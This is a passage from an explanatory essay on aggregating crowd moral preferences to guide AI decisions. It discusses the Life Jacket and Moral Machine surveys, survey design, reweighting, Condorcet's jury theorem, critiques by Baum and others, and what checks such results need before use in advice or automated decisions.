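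The interviews also have weaknesses. People may explain a choice with reasons that didn't produce it, and three pairs are too few to check whether they follow the rules they describe. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five decision strategies and asked which matched their own, many picked weighting the features and adding them up. But they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much, and some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

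### What a better questionnaire can fix

Several of these problems have practical remedies:

| Problem | Change to the survey | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary from day to day | repeat a few close scenarios in a later session | deciding which answer counts if the rater's view has changed |
| Raters are undecided | offer "I can't choose" and ask why | raters may use it to save effort |
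| Raters care about the overall pattern | show earlier decisions, or compare whole plans | each question takes longer to read |
| The description lacks a fact that matters | ask which fact would change the answer | the real decision-maker may not have that fact either |
| The wording favours one side | give different wordings to random halves of the sample | knowing which wording is neutral |

Repetition is the easiest check to add, but some participants drop out, as happened in the larger kidney study. Asking raters to return only once would lose fewer of them and is enough to measure how often they contradict themselves. If all 673 Life Jacket raters ranked the Titanic passengers again a week later, the standard error of the measured contradiction rate would be under two percentage points.

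The answers offered for "why can't you choose?" could include the four versions of the undecided option that Dickerson and colleagues gave language models: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. A fifth answer for human raters could be that strong reasons favour each patient. Keswani and colleagues' interview study suggests another way to find the point of indecision, by leaving one value blank and asking the rater to fill in the number that makes the two patients equal. People don't always trade features off the same way when they fill in a number as when they choose, so a survey should use both formats on some of the same pairs.

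For priorities about the whole pattern of decisions, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first and then interpreting their choices in light of them. But the Life Jacket raters' stated priorities explained little of what they chose, so the statements need checking. One way is to show raters the results of 100 decisions under two competing rules and ask which rule they would rather live under. In the village example, one such question is enough, because a rater can compare a plan that sends both deliveries to North with one that sends a delivery to each village, and pick the second.

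A questionnaire can't settle a view that the rater hasn't yet formed, or remove a prejudice that nearly all the raters share. Short interviews with some of the raters who have unsettled views would at least show whether their answers were moving towards a considered position or changing without direction. Collecting more answers from the same people won't correct a shared prejudice, so someone outside the group has to examine the result.

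## Deciding what the result may be used for

Whether a hospital or a car maker should follow a group's choices depends on who is in the group and why their preferences should bind anyone else.

### Whose priorities the models learned

The 673 Life Jacket raters were online workers from anywhere, about two-thirds of them men, and don't represent any particular population. Mohsin and colleagues say nobody should deploy a model trained on these data as an "ethical AI model". They collected the data to test methods of learning and aggregating preferences. They think a system that correctly combined a population's preferences could help people make hard decisions, but that would require a different sample.

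The Moral Machine's visitors selected themselves. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest treating them as a sample of the tech-savvy people most likely to buy driverless cars early, but the cars' behavior would also affect pedestrians who never buy one.

Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by *reweighting* it:

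weight of a rater = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 60% of the male Life Jacket raters and 45% of the female raters would save passenger A. With men making up two-thirds of the raters, A's overall share is 55%. To represent a population that is half female, each man gets a weight of 0.75 and each woman a weight of 1.5, which lowers A's share to 52.5%. Unequal weights also make the result less precise. The 673 weighted raters would give about as much information as 598 raters with equal weights.

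Awad and colleagues did this for their American respondents. They divided the respondents into 300 cells by combining six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five education levels, then compared each cell's share of the sample with its share in census data. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, and the five strongest preferences kept their order.

Twenty of the 300 cells had no respondents, and weighting cannot replace missing answers. These cells held less than 4% of the population, so the loss was small here, but it would be larger in countries where fewer people took part. Weighting also assumes that the people who took part resemble others in the same cell, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. A retired woman who plays an online game about driverless cars may differ from her neighbours in ways a census does not record. If she does,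 giving her answers more weight makes the error worse.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane are less worried in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021). They point out that many thousands of women, older people and others outside the typical profile answered, and that no demographic characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences. This is somewhat reassuring, but a large sample reduces only random error, and the demographic comparison covers only people who chose to visit the site and fill in an optional survey.

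Researchers also have to decide which population the result should represent. A worldwide average could count every visitor equally, which favours countries with many visitors, such as the United States and Russia. It could count every country equally, which gives Luxembourg as much influence as India, or weight countries by population, which gives India and China the most influence. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

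### Why a group's preferences might count

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that even though ethicists have disagreed about moral principles for centuries, a designer can still automate decisions by combining people's opinions. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians say we must divert it, and some deontologists say we must not. Strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance of surviving.

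Relying on experts wouldn't avoid the problem. Moral theories rest at least partly on intuitions about cases, so ignoring the public would make policy depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose answers also change with the framing of a question. This is a good argument against letting philosophers decide alone, but it doesn't show that the public's answer is correct.

A separate argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it would be unfair for programmers to impose their own ethics on everyone. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification. Savulescu and colleagues add that in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, although an elected government can legitimately pass an unpopular law.

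This argument supports asking the people who will live with the decisions, such as patients on a waiting list. It doesn't justify giving authority to 673 online workers. The food donation project was weak on this point because it built no models of the people who ate the food. A predicted vote is also not quite the same as having a say, because someone who votes in person can ask questions, explain a choice or refuse to take part. A person whose vote is cast by a model can do none of this unless the designers provide a way to inspect and withdraw the model.

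There is also a practical reason to know what people want. Awad and colleagues write that people's willingness to buy driverless cars and tolerate them on the road will depend on the rules the cars follow. A government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child. It can prepare for both without changing the policy.

### When pooling removes mistakes

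Conitzer and colleagues suggest that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined. *Condorcet's jury theorem* provides a mathematical basis for this idea. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

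If each rater is right with probability p = 0.55, a majority of 673 raters is almost always right. If p = 0.45, the majority is right only 0.5% of the time, so pooling the judgments of raters who are slightly worse than chance gives a much less reliable answer than asking any one of them.

It isn't enough for raters to be right more than half the time on average. Suppose they judge some scenarios well, but share a prejudice that misleads them in others:

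| Kind of scenario | Share of scenarios | One rater is right | Majority of 673 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared prejudice | 40% | 90% | almost always |
| Shared prejudice | 60% | 45% | less than 1% |
| All scenarios | 100% | 63% | 40% |

A randomly chosen rater would do better here than the majority. Across all the scenarios, the raters' errors are correlated because the same prejudice misleads many raters at once.

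Prediction errors weaken the effect further. If raters are right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters is right 85% of the time. Replacing each rater with a model that predicts their choices with 64% accuracy lowers this to 61%, even if the models' errors are independent.

The hardest condition to check is that one option is correct. In a jury trial, the defendant either did it or didn't, but there may be no correct answer to whether the life jacket should go to a child or to someone with a better chance of survival. If there is one, nobody can measure how often raters find it. Baum points out that judging the group's view by that same view would be circular. Anyone who claims that a crowd chooses well therefore needs a moral standard from outside the group, which is what the procedural justification was meant to avoid. The theorem therefore works best for factual questions within a moral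 decision, such as which patient will live longer with a new kidney.

### What people prefer and what is right

Savulescu and colleagues argue against following preferences just because they are strong. The Moral Machine didn't ask whether cars should save members of the respondent's own ethnic group first, but smaller studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. No policy should adopt such a preference, however many people hold it. Almost everyone once accepted the subordination of women, and a perfect survey at the time would have recorded that view.

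The philosopher John Harris goes further in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), accusing Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about driverless cars and the nature of morality. Savulescu and colleagues quote him as calling the work "useless" and finding it outrageous that individual preferences might decide who lives. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points to the less appealing results, including the preference for fit and wealthy people and the readiness to sacrifice old, overweight or homeless people.

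These objections defeat the claim that a group's preference settles the matter, but they don't show that it should count for nothing. Savulescu and colleagues hold that a widely shared intuition is some evidence for a moral view, unless its source is prejudice, and that agreement across cultures strengthens that evidence. Under the jury theorem, such agreement matters because people in distant cultures are less likely to share a local bias.

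### The choices a designer can't hand over

Baum argues that designers can't avoid ethics by letting society decide, because "society's view" doesn't exist until someone has settled three matters: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those people think), and *aggregation* (how to combine the answers). Each choice can change the result.

He illustrates standing with the speed of driverless cars. Fast driving saves the passengers time, while slower driving saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else. One study he cites found a 13% difference in energy use per mile depending on how the car is programmed. A system that learns from its passengers will tend to drive fast, because people outside the car have no say. Children are another example, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and most voting systems exclude them.

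How values are measured matters just as much. An environmentalist who drives fast would get a fast car if the system copied her driving, and an economical one if it asked her how people ought to drive. There is a case for treating either as her real view. In 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present, the annual discount rate ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worthless. Baum attributes much of that range to how the studies measured it.

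Strong convictions are particularly hard to aggregate. One person may believe that it is always wrong to pollute beyond some limit, and another that it is always wrong to restrict how people drive. If both treat their principle as absolute, their views cannot be averaged, and a designer who caps the strength of each view misrepresents both people.

The designer can't leave these decisions to a vote either, because someone must first decide who can vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere got the vote only after men voted to give it to them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum, considers people who make these choices to get the result they want.

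Baum concludes that the case for following society's combined view is weak, and that this strengthens the case for choosing an ethical theory in advance. The second conclusion doesn't quite follow because, as he acknowledges, a theory chosen in advance also has to settle whose interests count, for example whether to include future generations or animals. His argument better supports a demand for openness. A designer who uses a survey should publish and defend the three choices, and report whether reasonable alternatives would have changed the winner.

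### Quick answers to simple cases

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) object that quick answers to stylised cases are poor grounds for policy. The Moral Machine's cases are stylised in that, as Awad and colleagues concede, each character's fate is certain and the car identifies every child, doctor or criminal without error. A real car would have only probabilities. Someone who would save a child over an adult might not want a car to act on a 60% chance that a small figure is a child.

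Some evidence on whether more careful answers would differ comes from nine sliders, which users could set after the dilemmas to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report the settings of 585,531 users in their reply to Bigman and Gray. The settings matched the dilemma results in favoring humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. On four factors with weak effects in the dilemmas, including gender and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment.

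Social status was the exception, because users tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, which would normally pull the two measures together. This makes the agreement on other factors weaker evidence than it looks and the gap on status stronger evidence. Awad and colleagues think people would be unhappy to see a car act on their apparent bias against lower-status victims.

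The Moral Machine team generally replies to critics that public views should inform policymakers, not replace them. They say their data are not the final word and hope governments will organise inclusive public consultations. That answers much of the objection, provided that those who receive the results treat them the same way. Some may not, because a ranking based on 40 million decisions can easily look more authoritative than it is.

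### Filtering preferences through reflection and theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for using public preferences without simply adopting them. It is a collective version of *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The procedure has two main steps.

Researchers first screen the answers. They remove results that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood, and make sure that raters represent the population, understand the question and have time to think. Where possible, they also compare answers with behaviour. Some studies using virtual reality or realistic decisions about animals suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to imaginary dilemmas imply.

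In the second step, policymakers and other deliberators compare the surviving preferences with several serious moral theories. A preference gains support when more of the theories agree with it, and drops out if most of them reject it, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can help to clarify what people meant. For three of the Moral Machine preferences, the theories compare roughly as follows:

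| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view of the German commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | supports it | supports it | forbids sacrificing uninvolved people |
| Save the young | supports it | probably supports it | rejects it |
| Save women | rejects it | rejects it | rejects it |

Contractualism here means following the choice people would make if they didn't know who they would be in the accident. No theory in the table supports the preference for women, so it is excluded. Age is harder because some theories support the preference and others reject it, and Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for such cases. They think public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree, so the survey would have more influence on how age is treated than on how gender is.

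The filter's value depends on its screening, and their screening is lenient. They judge the Moral Machine data robust partly because, they say, users who read the written descriptions answered like those who relied on the pictures. But Awad and colleagues' supplement reports larger effects among users who opened the descriptions. The sliders also changed the result for social status, and Bigman and Gray found far more support for equal treatment when participants could choose it.

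Someone also has to choose the theories and the deliberators, so Baum's three choices must be made again in another form. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, distinguishes social aggregation, which combines people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines values within a judgment. The procedure does both, and keeping them separate at least lets outsiders see whether the public or the panel decided a given point.

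A referendum would be simpler than this approach. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the two in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, using the question of whether health services should hold patients responsible for their own illnesses. They find that a referendum appears to secure legitimacy through a direct vote but often gives a coarse answer that misses people's reasons.

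Designers can also limit the model by fixing some priorities in advance and learning only the rest, as Mohsin and colleagues suggest. For example, a hospital could require that income never count. Deleting income from the data wouldn't guarantee this, because health and other features may still be correlated with it. The hospital would therefore have to compare the model's choices for rich and poor patients.

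### Description, advice and automatic decision

The more a result does on its own, the more its users need to check. Each row of the table adds to the conditions above it:

| Use | What to check |
|---|---|
| Description | how researchers recruited the raters; the results with and without weights; the wording of the questions; how large the dissenting groups are |
| Advice | accuracy against real votes by the relevant population in similar cases; whether the people affected took part; which features ethics or law rules out; whether the person advised has the time, facts and authority to disagree |
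| Automatic decision | legal permission; an accountable body that has approved whose views count and how to combine them; an error rate agreed in advance; a fallback for close or unfamiliar cases; a way to appeal and correct mistakes |

The Life Jacket data can describe what 673 online workers chose in late 2020, and the Moral Machine data can describe what its visitors chose. Neither supports a headline about what "people" or "society" would do. Descriptions of the results also need to include when the choices were made. Awad and colleagues note that they measured opinion before driverless cars had faced such dilemmas, and that it may change once real people with names and families have died.

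The Life Jacket models would not be accurate enough to use for advice even with a representative sample. The best of them predicted the wrong winner in 11 of 29 shared scenarios, and a doctor who heard that "the public would choose A" might trust the prediction too much. A better advisory system would show the predicted split, how often predictions with a similar margin were right, and whether raters gave stable answers to such cases. The doctor should record a judgment before seeing the prediction. The hospital can then check how often the advice changes decisions and whether anyone still disagrees with it.

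An automatic system needs the strongest justification because nobody reviews its choices before they take effect. Using the system only as a last resort, as Noothigattu and colleagues propose, makes its decisions rarer but doesn't make each one more legitimate. A gap in the law may instead be a reason to ask a legislature to fill it. Averaging also gives minorities less than a proportional say, and the body that approves the system would have to correct this or accept it openly.

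Breaking ties in a kidney exchange is one of the easier uses to defend. The model chooses only between plans that save the same number of patients, the hospital can publish the rule beforehand, and staff have time to stop a match that looks wrong. When a car's brakes fail, there is no time to refer a close call to a person, so the carmaker would have to choose a fallback in advance, such as keeping the car in its lane and slowing it by any remaining means.
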